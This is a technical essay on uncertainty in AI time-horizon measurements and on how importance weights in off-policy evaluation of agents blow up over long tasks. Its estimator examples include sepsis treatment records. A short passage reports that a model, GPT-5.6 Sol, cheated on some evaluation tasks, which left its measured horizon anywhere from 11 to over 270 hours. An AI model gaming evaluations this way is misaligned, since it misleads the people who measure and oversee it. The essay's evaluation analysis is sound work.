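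Noise of this kind biases the estimated horizon as well as making it less certain. Tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. As a crude check, Barry capped every task at eight hours, and recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. Barry then tried a more elaborate check, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which involves adding extra noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. The correction is therefore very rough, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

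ErnestScribbler's later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Independent errors partly cancel across many tasks, but an error that affects every task in the same way does not. If every human time t in METR's formula is too large by a factor c, the fitted horizon h is too large by the same factor and β does not change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

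METR also ignores failed human attempts, which biases its horizons in the opposite direction from the bias Barry tried to remove. Someone who works on a task for six hours without finishing has shown that it can take longer than six hours. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR says it ignores them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Given both corrections, it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

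### Longer tasks, cheating and judgment

The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". Faisal writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. However, the human times in the new suite of longer tasks are mostly estimates. Timing four experts on a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of their work, and some of them might fail. The new suite reduces the need to extrapolate, but it relies more on the kind of estimate that Barry found noisiest.

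The update also includes open-ended tasks, which need human judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. There are few such tasks, and Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

Even when scoring is automatic, a result can depend on how cheating is counted. In June 2026 METR said that it could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Bootstrapping does not account for this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same scoring rule.

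Tasks that are long in the intended sense may also become hard to find. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Cotra points out that most software projects that take a person months can be divided into smaller pieces too, though less cleanly. She doubts that the time horizon remains a useful concept for work that takes several weeks. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

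### Comparisons between models and the long-run trend

METR has replied to criticism of the wide intervals by saying that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves, and that the trend matters more than any single estimate. The first point follows from testing all models on the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, every strong model's measured horizon rises, and part of the error cancels in the ratio between two of them. For two models with equally uncertain horizons, the ratio is more certain than either horizon only if the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.6, the factor of 1.9 in the earlier example would shrink to 1.8. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

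Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that METR's chart may be good for comparing AIs' abilities even where its estimates in hours are wrong. Their second model gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. After a simple rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

The trend is robust because the horizons span a wide range. They grow from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of about 200, or 7.7 doublings. If the latest estimate were too high by a factor of two, the true number of doublings would be 6.7, and the doubling time calculated from those two models would be about 15% longer. An error that scaled all the human times by the same factor would not change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

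Over shorter periods, the trend depends more on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Errors in the human times could also distort the trend if they vary with task length. For example, if METR assigned its most skilled people to the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

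## How importance weights multiply when old logs are reused

The variance of a success rate is no longer limited to 1/4 when an evaluator reweights another agent's logs. The most direct method, trajectory importance sampling, multiplies each logged run's return by that run's importance weight and averages the results.

### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Under the target policy π it is

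P_π(τ) = p(s_1) · π(a_1|s_1) · T(s_2|s_1, a_1) · π(a_2|s_2) · T(s_3|s_2, a_2) ⋯ π(a_H|s_H)

Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t the action taken in it, p gives the probabilities of the starting situation, and T gives those of the environment's response. Under the behaviour policy μ the formula is the same except that μ replaces π. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels p and every T, which leaves one ratio per decision:

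ρ = [π(a_1|s_1)/μ(a_1|s_1)] × [π(a_2|s_2)/μ(a_2|s_2)] × ⋯ × [π(a_H|s_H)/μ(a_H|s_H)]

The evaluator therefore needs to know only the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions, not how often a server times out or what a web search returns. This works only if both agents face the same environment. If the company has replaced its test server since last month, the T factors differ and no longer cancel.

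The estimate is the average of ρG over the n logged runs, where G is a run's return. Its expected value, when μ produces the runs, is

Σ P_μ(τ) · [P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · G(τ)

with both sums over all possible trajectories. The right-hand side is the value of π, so the estimate is unbiased as long as there is coverage. Setting G = 1 for every run shows that the weights themselves average exactly 1, whatever the two policies are.

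### A small difference at every step

Suppose that at each decision the coding agent either edits a file or runs the tests. Last month's version does each half the time, and this month's version edits 60% of the time. Each logged edit contributes a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each logged test run a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the old agent's logs the ratio averages 1, and its square averages (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. A run's weight is the product of its ratios. Because the decisions are independent, these averages multiply across decisions, so the weight of a run with H decisions has mean 1, mean square 1.04^H and variance 1.04^H − 1.

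Independence between decisions simplifies the calculation but isn't necessary. Suppose the squared ratio at each decision averages at least 1.04, whatever happened before it. Averaging over the last decision, then the one before it, and so on shows that the square of the multiplied ratios averages at least 1.04^H. This argument also covers agents whose decisions depend on their whole transcript.

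The effective sample size translates this into a number of runs. For weights w_1 to w_n it is

(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

which equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single run has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, recall that it is approximately n divided by the mean square of the weight, when the weights average 1. For 10,000 logs in the 60/40 example, that gives:

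| Decisions (H) | Median weight | Mean square of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 4,564 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 1,407 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 23 | 434 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 | 198 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 2,551 | 4 |

By this measure, 10,000 logs of a 200-step task are worth about as much as four fresh runs of the new agent. That number falls faster with task length when the policies differ more. If the new version edited 90% of the time, the mean square would grow by a factor of 1.64 per step, and the same 10,000 logs would be worth 71 runs at 10 steps and less than one at 19. If it always edited, only logs consisting entirely of edits would have any weight, and 10,000 logs of a 13-step task would contain about one.

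### The typical run and the rare run

As the number of steps H grows, the median weight falls towards zero while the mean stays at 1. A typical old run has equal numbers of edits and test runs, so its weight is (1.2 × 0.8)^(H/2), or 0.96^(H/2). At 500 steps that is 0.00004. Rare runs with many more edits than usual keep the mean at 1. At 500 steps, about half of the total weight belongs to runs with at least 300 edits. The new agent produces such a run about half the time, but the old agent does so only about once in 220,000 runs.

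Suppose that an evaluator has 10,000 logs of this 500-step task and that every run succeeds, whichever agent does it. The true success rate is 1, and the estimate is the average weight. In a typical set of logs that average is about 0.3, and the standard error computed from the same logs is about 0.1, so the evaluator would report a success rate between 0.1 and 0.5. The real standard error is about 180. The computed one is much smaller because the logs contain none of the rare runs with very large weights.

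Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed the same failure with 100 two-way choices, which the sampler made with 50/50 odds and the target with 70/30 odds. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of one million draws and understated the actual error. They also proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the computed variance has probably dropped below that tolerance. The bound on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the million-draw example is a more practical warning than the theorem.

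### The exponential theorems

In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon*, Liu and colleagues proved both halves of this picture for Markov decision processes in general. Their Theorem 3 describes the typical run. It assumes that under the old policy the sequence of states and actions is Harris ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into the same long-run pattern from any starting point and keeps returning to every part of it. It also assumes that the logarithm of the ratio π/μ varies continuously with the state and action. Then, with probability 1,

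ρ^(1/H) → e^(−c) as H grows

where c is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits in the long run. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the average is over the old agent's actions. It is positive whenever the policies differ, so the weight of a typical run shrinks exponentially, and the weighted return shrinks with it. In the 60/40 example c is 0.0204, and the weight shrinks by about 2% per step.

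In the proof, taking the logarithm of the weight turns the product into a sum, and the average term converges to −c by the law of large numbers.

Theorem 4 bounds the variance. It needs two further assumptions. One is a drift condition. There must be a function B, never below 1, whose expected value shrinks by a constant factor at each step whenever the process is outside some central set of states and actions. The other is that the logarithm of each ratio is bounded, so that no logged action is impossible under π. For all H above some threshold, the variance of the estimate from a single run is then at least

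(v²/4) · exp(Hc² / (8c_1²‖B‖)) − v²

where v is the value of π, c_1 is a constant that depends on the process, and ‖B‖ is the largest value of B. In the other direction, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the squared ratio averages at most M² in every state, the variance is at most H²M^(2H) − v². For n runs, both bounds are divided by n.

To prove the lower bound, let p be the probability that a run's weighted return exceeds v/2. The mean is v, and the other runs contribute at most v/2 to it, so the runs above v/2 must contribute at least v/2. Their average is therefore at least v/(2p), and they add at least p · (v/(2p))² = v²/(4p) to the mean square. Typical weights shrink exponentially, so p does too, and the bound v²/(4p) grows exponentially.

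The theorem's bound is trivial if B has no largest value, because the exponent is then zero. The proof also treats v as a constant. If the success rate falls exponentially with H, the factor v² can cancel the growth, although the error relative to v still grows. Language-model agents don't satisfy the ergodicity assumption, because their histories never repeat, so the step-by-step argument above is more useful for them.

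Xie and colleagues illustrate the growth with a simpler case. They assume that the steps are independent and identically distributed, that the ratios have upper and lower limits, and that every run earns a reward of 1 at the end. By the central limit theorem the logarithm of the weight is then roughly normal, so the weight is roughly log-normal. If V is the variance of the logarithm of one ratio, the variance of the weight is about e^(HV) − 1. (Their formula for the mean of the logarithm has a stray minus sign. That mean is negative, as in Theorem 3.)

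In the 60/40 example, V is 0.0411, so the log-normal formula gives a mean squared weight of 61 at 100 steps and 840 million at 500 steps. The exact figures are 50 and 330 million. The estimates are too high because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the middle of a distribution well but not the far tail, and the variance of the weights depends on that tail.

### How many logs are enough

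Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that an accurate estimate can require far fewer logs than a calculation from variance alone gives. For a 500-step task, that calculation gives hundreds of millions. Let L be the KL divergence of the logged distribution from the target's, which is the average of log ρ over the runs that the new agent would make. Let s be the typical spread of log ρ over those runs. They proved that a sample several factors of e^s larger than e^L is sufficient for an accurate estimate, and that a sample several factors of e^s smaller than e^L is not. The proof that the smaller sample is insufficient uses a return that equals 1 on every run, as in the example of the agent that never fails.

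The binomial distribution, one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, covers the 60/40 case. L is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201 per step, or 10.07 for 500 steps, and e^10.07 is about 24,000. The mean square of the weight over 500 steps is about 330 million.

The transition is centred on 24,000 logs, with a spread s of 4.4, which is a factor of e^4.4, or about 85, in each direction. Nine times out of ten, 24,000 logs include no run with 300 or more edits, and those runs carry half of the total weight. An evaluator needs millions of logs for a reliable answer.

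Even so, the variance overstates how many logs are needed. With 330 million logs, the standard error of the average weight is 1, as large as the quantity being estimated, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 33 billion. But the typical error with 330 million logs is already about 0.1. The two figures differ because the variance depends on the squared weights, and about half of the mean square comes from runs with at least 346 edits, which the old agent produces less than once in 10^17 runs. The new agent produces them only about once in 80,000 runs, so leaving them out hardly changes the estimate of its success rate.

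Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but not necessary, because the mean squared error can be infinite even when the actual error is almost always small. The sample size given by the KL criterion is at most about the mean square of the weight, and can be about that large. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that the mean square gives the right order of sample size when the weights of the target's own runs stay close enough to their average. The 60/40 example does not meet this condition from 20 steps onwards. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that the two criteria give the same rates of growth in the simulation of rare events.

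For long logs, the KL criterion only slows the growth in the required sample size. In the 60/40 example, that size doubles about every 18 steps under the mean-square criterion and about every 34 steps under the KL criterion.

### When the weights stay small

A decision changes the weight only if the two policies give the logged action different probabilities. If the new version edits 60% of the time at 20 decisions and otherwise behaves exactly like the old one, the mean square of the weight is 1.04^20, or 2.2, whether the run has 20 decisions or 2,000. The changed decisions may lead the agent into quite different situations, but the ratios there are still 1. The mean square grows exponentially in k, the number of decisions at which the policies differ, and it grows exponentially in H only if k rises in proportion to H.

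For example, the method in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* recommends a treatment only where similar patients seem to have several reasonable options. Its policies had effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Other recent attempts on the same hospital data had a few hundred or fewer.

The weights also stay bounded if the policies grow more alike as tasks get longer. If no ratio exceeds 1 + C/H for some constant C, no weight can exceed (1 + C/H)^H, which is less than e^C. With C = 1, every weight stays below 2.72 at any length. Xie and colleagues find that in this case their estimator's error matches, up to a constant factor, the error from averaging the agent's own runs.

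The mean square of the weights stays bounded under a weaker condition. If the old agent edits half the time and the new one does so with probability 0.5 + ε, the mean square is (1 + 4ε²)^H, which stays bounded if ε shrinks as 1/√H. A gap of 5 percentage points at 100 steps, or half a point at 10,000, keeps the mean square below e and the effective sample size above a third of the number of logs. A developer who updates an agent in small increments might keep the gap that small. An evaluator who receives a finished new version can't control the gap, which won't shrink just because the task is longer.

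### Checking the weights

An evaluator can compute the effective sample size from the logs, but the result tends to be too high. For 200 steps and 10,000 logs in the 60/40 example, it would usually be around 50 instead of the 4 in the table, because the runs with the largest weights are missing. A low value is therefore good evidence that the logs are inadequate, but a high value is weaker evidence that they are adequate. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on the KL divergence when the mean square is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer to use the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold.

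Both measures can miss a gap in coverage. Suppose the new agent takes a certain shortcut in half its runs, the old agent took it in one run in a million, and the two otherwise behave the same way. A log of 10,000 of the old agent's runs almost certainly contains no examples of the shortcut, so every run in it has a weight of about 1/2. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible, and the largest weight is a tiny share of the total. The average weight does show the gap. It is about 1/2 when it should be 1, because half of the new agent's behaviour is missing from the log.

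Even when the average weight is near 1, the logs may lack some of the new agent's behaviour. If the missing behaviour occurs in one in a thousand of the new agent's runs, the average weight is 0.999, yet that behaviour may be the disaster the evaluator wanted to know about.

### Weights in hospital records

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the collapse using records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The average stay included 13 decisions. The learned policy always chose the same action in a given state, so a patient's record had a non-zero weight only if the doctors had matched the policy's choice every time.

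Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the number was only 167. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the formula above gives either the same number or a lower one.

The 25 surviving patient records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 decisions, because a short record has fewer chances to depart from the policy. When the evaluators tested a policy of never treating anyone, the only records left were from untreated patients, who were less ill to begin with. One estimator, which divides by the total weight to reduce variance, ranked that policy above all the others. Estimators that didn't divide by the total gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. These included per-decision and doubly robust versions, which shorten or correct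 the product. Gottesman and colleagues advise evaluators always to examine the distribution of the weights.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, varied the number of decisions while keeping the patients and the hours the same. They divided each stay into steps of eight, four, two or one hours and trained policies for each step size. With about 2,750 test patients, the effective sample size was 306 for eight-hour steps, 162 for four, 81 for two and 48 for one.

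The decline is much gentler than a fixed gap per step would produce. Sun and Tang capped the largest weights and chose policies partly for having a large enough effective sample size, with a lower cutoff for shorter steps. For a second family of policies, trained with a different model of the doctors' behaviour, the figures were 431 at eight hours, 67 at four and 160 at one, so they didn't fall steadily.

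Nobody recorded the probabilities with which hospital doctors chose treatments, so evaluators have to estimate μ, and errors in those estimates multiply too. In an evaluation of stroke treatments, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14. That patient alone would raise the average weight, which should be 1, to more than 20 billion. If the probabilities behind the weights had been correct, the chance of seeing so large a weight anywhere in the data would have been less than one in 20 billion, so the estimated probabilities were almost certainly wrong for at least some patients.

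## Estimators that shorten or correct the product of weights

A reward at step 3 cannot depend on a decision at step 80, yet trajectory importance sampling multiplies it by the ratio for that decision. The simplest way to reduce the variance is to leave such ratios out. Other estimators limit the size of the weights or apply them only to prediction errors. Each of these methods helps on some tasks, but none of them stops the variance from growing exponentially in general.

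### A separate weight for each reward

Write u_t for the ratio π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t) at step t, and W_t for the product of the first t ratios. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward by the ratios up to its own step, so one logged run contributes

W_1·r_1 + W_2·r_2 + … + W_H·r_H

The estimate remains unbiased because the later ratios average 1, whatever has happened up to step t.

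In the 60/40 example, suppose a run earns 1/H at every step, so its return is always 1. At 200 steps, using per-decision weights instead of whole-run weights reduces the variance of a single run's estimate from 2,550 to 83. At 500 steps, it reduces the variance from 330 million to 1.7 million. The factor by which the variance falls grows only about as fast as H², while each further step still multiplies the per-decision variance by nearly 1.04.

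Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this in their Theorem 5, under the same assumptions as their bound for whole-run weights. They allow for a discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1). Beyond some number of steps, the reward at step t adds at least

γ^(2t−2) · (E_π[r_t])²/4 · exp(tc²/(8c_1²‖B‖))

to the mean square of the estimate, with the same constants as before. Their Corollary 2 follows directly. If γ is close enough to 1 and the new agent's average reward per step settles at a positive level, the variance grows exponentially.

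Corollary 3 gives two conditions under which the variance grows no faster than H². One is that Uγ is at most 1, where U is the largest ratio that any single decision can have. Without discounting, this means that no ratio exceeds 1, and since the ratios average 1, the two policies must be identical. In the 60/40 example U is 1.2, so γ can be at most 0.83, and the reward at step 14 counts for less than a tenth as much as the reward at step 1. Theorem 5 also has a less strict upper bound that uses the average squared ratio. It allows γ = 0.98 here, which makes the reward at step 100 count for about a seventh as much as the reward at step 1. That is still too much discounting for evaluating whether a 500-step task ends in success.

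The other condition is that the new agent's expected reward shrinks exponentially, for example because most runs have ended. In the 60/40 example, the reward would have to shrink by more than a sixth with every step.

On pass-or-fail tasks, per-decision weighting gives the same estimate as weighting the whole run, because every reward before the last is zero and the sum reduces to W_H·r_H. If a task has intermediate checkpoints, the evaluator can credit each one at the step where the agent reaches it, as long as undoing it later counts as a negative reward. The estimator then weights early checkpoints by short products, but it still weights the last one by the full product.

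Per-decision weighting also needs detailed logs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which proposes it for evaluating such agents, requires a complete record of actions, their probabilities and their outcomes.

### Why removing ratios can raise the variance

Liu and colleagues built three two-step examples to show that shorter products do not always mean lower variance. In one of them the probabilities match the 60/40 example. The first step pays 1 whatever the agent does, while the second pays 1 for running the tests and nothing for editing. The new agent's value is therefore 1.4. Four logged runs are possible, all equally likely:

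| Logged run | Weight | Return | Whole-run estimate | Per-decision estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit, edit | 1.44 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| edit, test | 0.96 | 2 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| test, edit | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| test, test | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Both estimates average 1.4, but the variance is 0.12 with whole-run weights and 0.2448 with per-decision weights.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. Dropping the second ratio from the first reward cuts the variance of that reward's term from 0.0816 to 0.04, while the second term's variance is 0.1728 either way. But with whole-run weights, the covariance between the two terms is −0.0672. When the agent runs the tests at step 2, the second term rises from zero and the ratio of 0.8 lowers the first term, so the errors partly cancel. Under per-decision weighting, that ratio no longer affects the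 first term, and the covariance is +0.016.

In the other two examples, running the tests gives a reward of 1 at both steps. The last column below is for weighting by state distributions, which the next section covers.

| Share of test runs by the new agent | Whole-run | Per-decision | State distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% at both steps, only step 2 depends on the action | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.20 |
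| 40%, then 60% | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
| 40% at both steps | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

Liu and colleagues also proved that per-decision weighting cannot do worse if runs with larger weights tend to have larger weighted rewards. They expect this when the new agent favours runs with higher rewards. In the two examples where per-decision weighting does worse, the new agent is more likely to choose the action with the lower reward. An evaluator checking whether an update has made an agent worse therefore cannot rely on this guarantee.

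The loss can be much bigger than in these examples. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, tested an agent that moves along a line until it reaches either end. Every step before the last carries a penalty of 1, and the final step gives a reward of b at the right end and −b at the left. In the largest version, the mean squared error was 0.30 with whole-run weights and 15.2 with per-decision weights. The likely reason is that per-decision weighting stops the final reward and the earlier penalties from cancelling. On a direct trip to the right, the penalties add up to b − 1, so the return is only 1. Whole-run weighting multiplies that small return by one weight, while per-decision weighting multiplies the reward and the penalties by different weights.

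### Dividing by the total weight

Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps an estimated success rate between 0 and 1 but biases it. With a single logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's return, so on average it equals the old agent's value. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the average moves from the old agent's value towards the new agent's as logs accumulate. On a long task, a few runs can hold most of the weight, so a large log may still give an estimate with the bias of a small one. The estimate is then likely to make the new agent look too similar to the old one.

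For large n, the variance is about E[ρ²(G − v)²]/n. This is zero if every run succeeds, which solves the problem of the agent that never fails. If 60% of runs succeed regardless of their weight, the variance in the 60/40 example is 0.24 × 1.04^H/n, which again grows exponentially with H.

With a small sample, the method can give a wrong estimate with a standard error of zero. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions between editing and running the tests, and a run fails only if the agent never runs the tests. The old agent edits half the time and the new one 90% of the time. The old agent then fails once in 1,024 runs and the new one 35% of the time, so the new agent's success rate is 0.65. Nine times out of ten, a log of 100 of the old agent's runs contains no failure. The weighted estimate is then exactly 1 for the log and for every bootstrap resample, so the computed standard error is zero.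 If one failure does appear, its weight is 357 and the estimate drops to around 0.15.

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the number of logged runs weighted importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their example, the new agent always picks the one action that leads to success, and the old agent picks between two actions at random. The estimate is 0 until the log contains a run in which the old agent happened to pick the successful action every time, and 1 from then on. With 20 decisions per run, it takes about 727,000 logged runs to have an even chance of including one like that.

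Dividing by the total weight can even increase the variance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that, in large samples, this division is equivalent to subtracting v from every return before weighting and adding it back afterwards. Subtracting a different number, β, usually works better. The best β is the covariance of ρ and ρG divided by the variance of ρ. Their result is for single decisions, but the algebra also works if a whole run counts as one action. In the ten-decision example, the best β is 0.11, far from the true value v of 0.65. The variance per run is 15.8 without any correction, 54.8 when dividing by the total weight and 14.1 with the best β. Calculating the best β from the logs requires the same rare failures that the log of 100 runs usually lacks.

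### Clipping the largest weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit c with c. For returns between 0 and 1, the variance is then at most c/n, whatever the length of the task, instead of growing exponentially. But clipping also biases the estimate, and this bias tends to increase with the length of the task.

With c = 10 in the ten-decision example, the estimated success rate converges to 0.36 instead of 0.65 as the number of logs increases. A typical log of 100 runs without a failure gives 0.35 with a standard error of 0.13, so the 95% interval misses the true rate. The estimated failure rate is even less accurate, converging to 0.01 instead of 0.35, because the runs that matter most lose almost all of their weight. Estimating both rates is an easy way to notice the problem, since they should add up to 1 but add up to only 0.37.

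The bias grows with the length of the task. For the 500-step task on which the new agent always succeeds, the estimate clipped at 50 converges to about 0.13 instead of the true success rate of 1. With 10,000 logs, its standard error is at most 0.07.

Clipping distorts an estimate less when each weight covers only one decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treated each turn of a conversation as a separate problem and clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Treating turns separately avoids the long product but leaves out how an earlier choice changes the later conversation, and the paper does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

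High variance can also make it hard to check whether the weights are right. Correct weights should make patients who received different treatment sequences look alike on average. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) checked this in sepsis records with up to 18 decisions, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. They concluded that either the models behind the weights were wrong or incomplete, or the check was too noisy for tasks of this length.

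### Leaving out decisions that don't matter

Some ratios can go because the decision has no bearing on the result. Split a run's weight into two factors, A and B, where A contains the ratios that the evaluator wants to drop and averages 1. Guo and colleagues start from the identity

E[A·B·G] = E[B·G] + Cov(A, B·G)

The left side is the new agent's value, so dropping A causes a bias the size of the covariance.

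Bossens and Thomas use this to drop every ratio from states where the choice of action makes little difference. In their line-walking task, the agent can choose its direction only near the start and the ends. Everywhere else, a "lift" carries it onwards whatever it does. Between the shortest and longest lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.0067 to 0.30 with all ratios included, but only from 0.0019 to 0.0031 without the ratios from the lift states. The bound on the variance still grows exponentially, but with the largest number of decisions that matter in any run rather than with H.

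The line-walking task suits the method unusually well. On a simulated taxi task, where few decisions are irrelevant, dropping ratios reduced the error of weighted importance sampling by only about 3% at an effective length of 1,000 steps and increased it by 7% at 250 steps.

Guo and colleagues drop the oldest ratios instead. For each reward, their algorithm keeps the k most recent ratios and chooses k to minimise an estimate of squared bias plus variance. On a task made of 50 nearly independent episodes, its error was at most about a tenth of the other estimators' errors. Bossens and Thomas tested it on the line-walking task, where the first move determines the final reward, and found that it did far worse than keeping all the ratios. In the largest version, its error was 23.7, against 0.30 with all the ratios kept. An early design decision in a coding task may similarly affect the results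 of the tests at the end.

The evaluator also has to find out which decisions are irrelevant. Testing the covariance on the logs requires estimating a quantity that contains the full product of ratios, so the test is least reliable on long tasks, which need it most. Bossens and Thomas instead fit a model of the environment and drop a state if the predicted values of its actions are nearly equal, but errors in the model then bias the estimate. For a language-model agent, even differences in wording may matter. The two transcripts that Bjarnason and colleagues compared first diverged over wording, and only one of the runs solved the issue.

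Knowledge of how the agents work is safer than a statistical test. If both agents choose among the same fixed subroutines, each at least J steps long, the product needs a ratio only for each choice of subroutine. Guo and colleagues show that the exponent in the worst-case variance then falls from H to H/J. They also consider subroutines that always end in the same distribution of states, such as one that returns a robot's arm to a default position. An evaluator can cut the run there and weight the two parts separately, because nothing before the cut affects what follows. In a simulated taxi task, cutting each run when the taxi picked up its passenger reduced the error about tenfold.

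### Predicting the outcome and weighting the errors

Doubly robust estimation combines importance weights with a model that predicts returns. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted reward from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. Let V̂(s) be the average of these predictions over the new agent's choice of action. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards through each logged run, starting from X_(H+1) = 0:

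X_t = V̂(s_t) + u_t · (r_t + X_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

X_1 is the run's estimate of the new agent's value. Setting every prediction to zero gives per-decision importance sampling.

At one step in the 60/40 example, the model predicts a 70% chance of success after an edit and 50% after a test run, so V̂ is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. The old agent edited, which has a ratio of 1.2, and earned no reward at this step. If the rest of the run gives X_(t+1) = 0.8, the result is 0.1 above the predicted 0.7, and X_t = 0.62 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Per-decision weighting would give 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, because it multiplies the whole outcome by the ratio instead of only the 0.1 error.

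Wrong predictions do not bias the estimate if the evaluator knows the old agent's probabilities. Averaged over the old agent's choices, u_t·Q̂ is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.62, the same as V̂, so the predictions cancel. For the predictions to cancel, the model must be fitted on different runs from those it helps to evaluate, so Jiang and Li split the logs in two, use each half to fit a model for the other, and average the results. The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the old agent's probabilities are also estimates, only one of the two models needs to be right.

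Huang and Jiang (2020), in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, write out the recursion as a single sum:

V̂(s_1) + Σ W_t · (r_t + V̂(s_(t+1)) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

The estimate starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for each step. Unlike per-decision weighting, this can help on pass-or-fail tasks, because the predictions change during the run even though the only reward comes at the end.

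### The variance that remains

Jiang and Li derived the variance exactly. Let Q and V be the true values that Q̂ and V̂ estimate, and let Δ be the error Q̂ − Q. Given everything before step t, and without discounting,

Var(X_t) = Var(V(s_t)) + E[Var(u_t·Δ | s_t)] + E[u_t²·Var(r_t)] + E[u_t²·Var(X_(t+1))]

The first term comes from randomness in the next state. The second comes from the old agent's random choice of action and disappears if the predictions are perfect. The third comes from randomness in the reward. The fourth is the variance from all later steps, multiplied by the squared ratio. Applying the formula repeatedly multiplies the variance from a late step by the squares of all the ratios before it.

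The weights multiply the uncertainty from every source except the draw of the starting state. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore add no more uncertainty than in on-policy evaluation, provided that the starting state reveals them.

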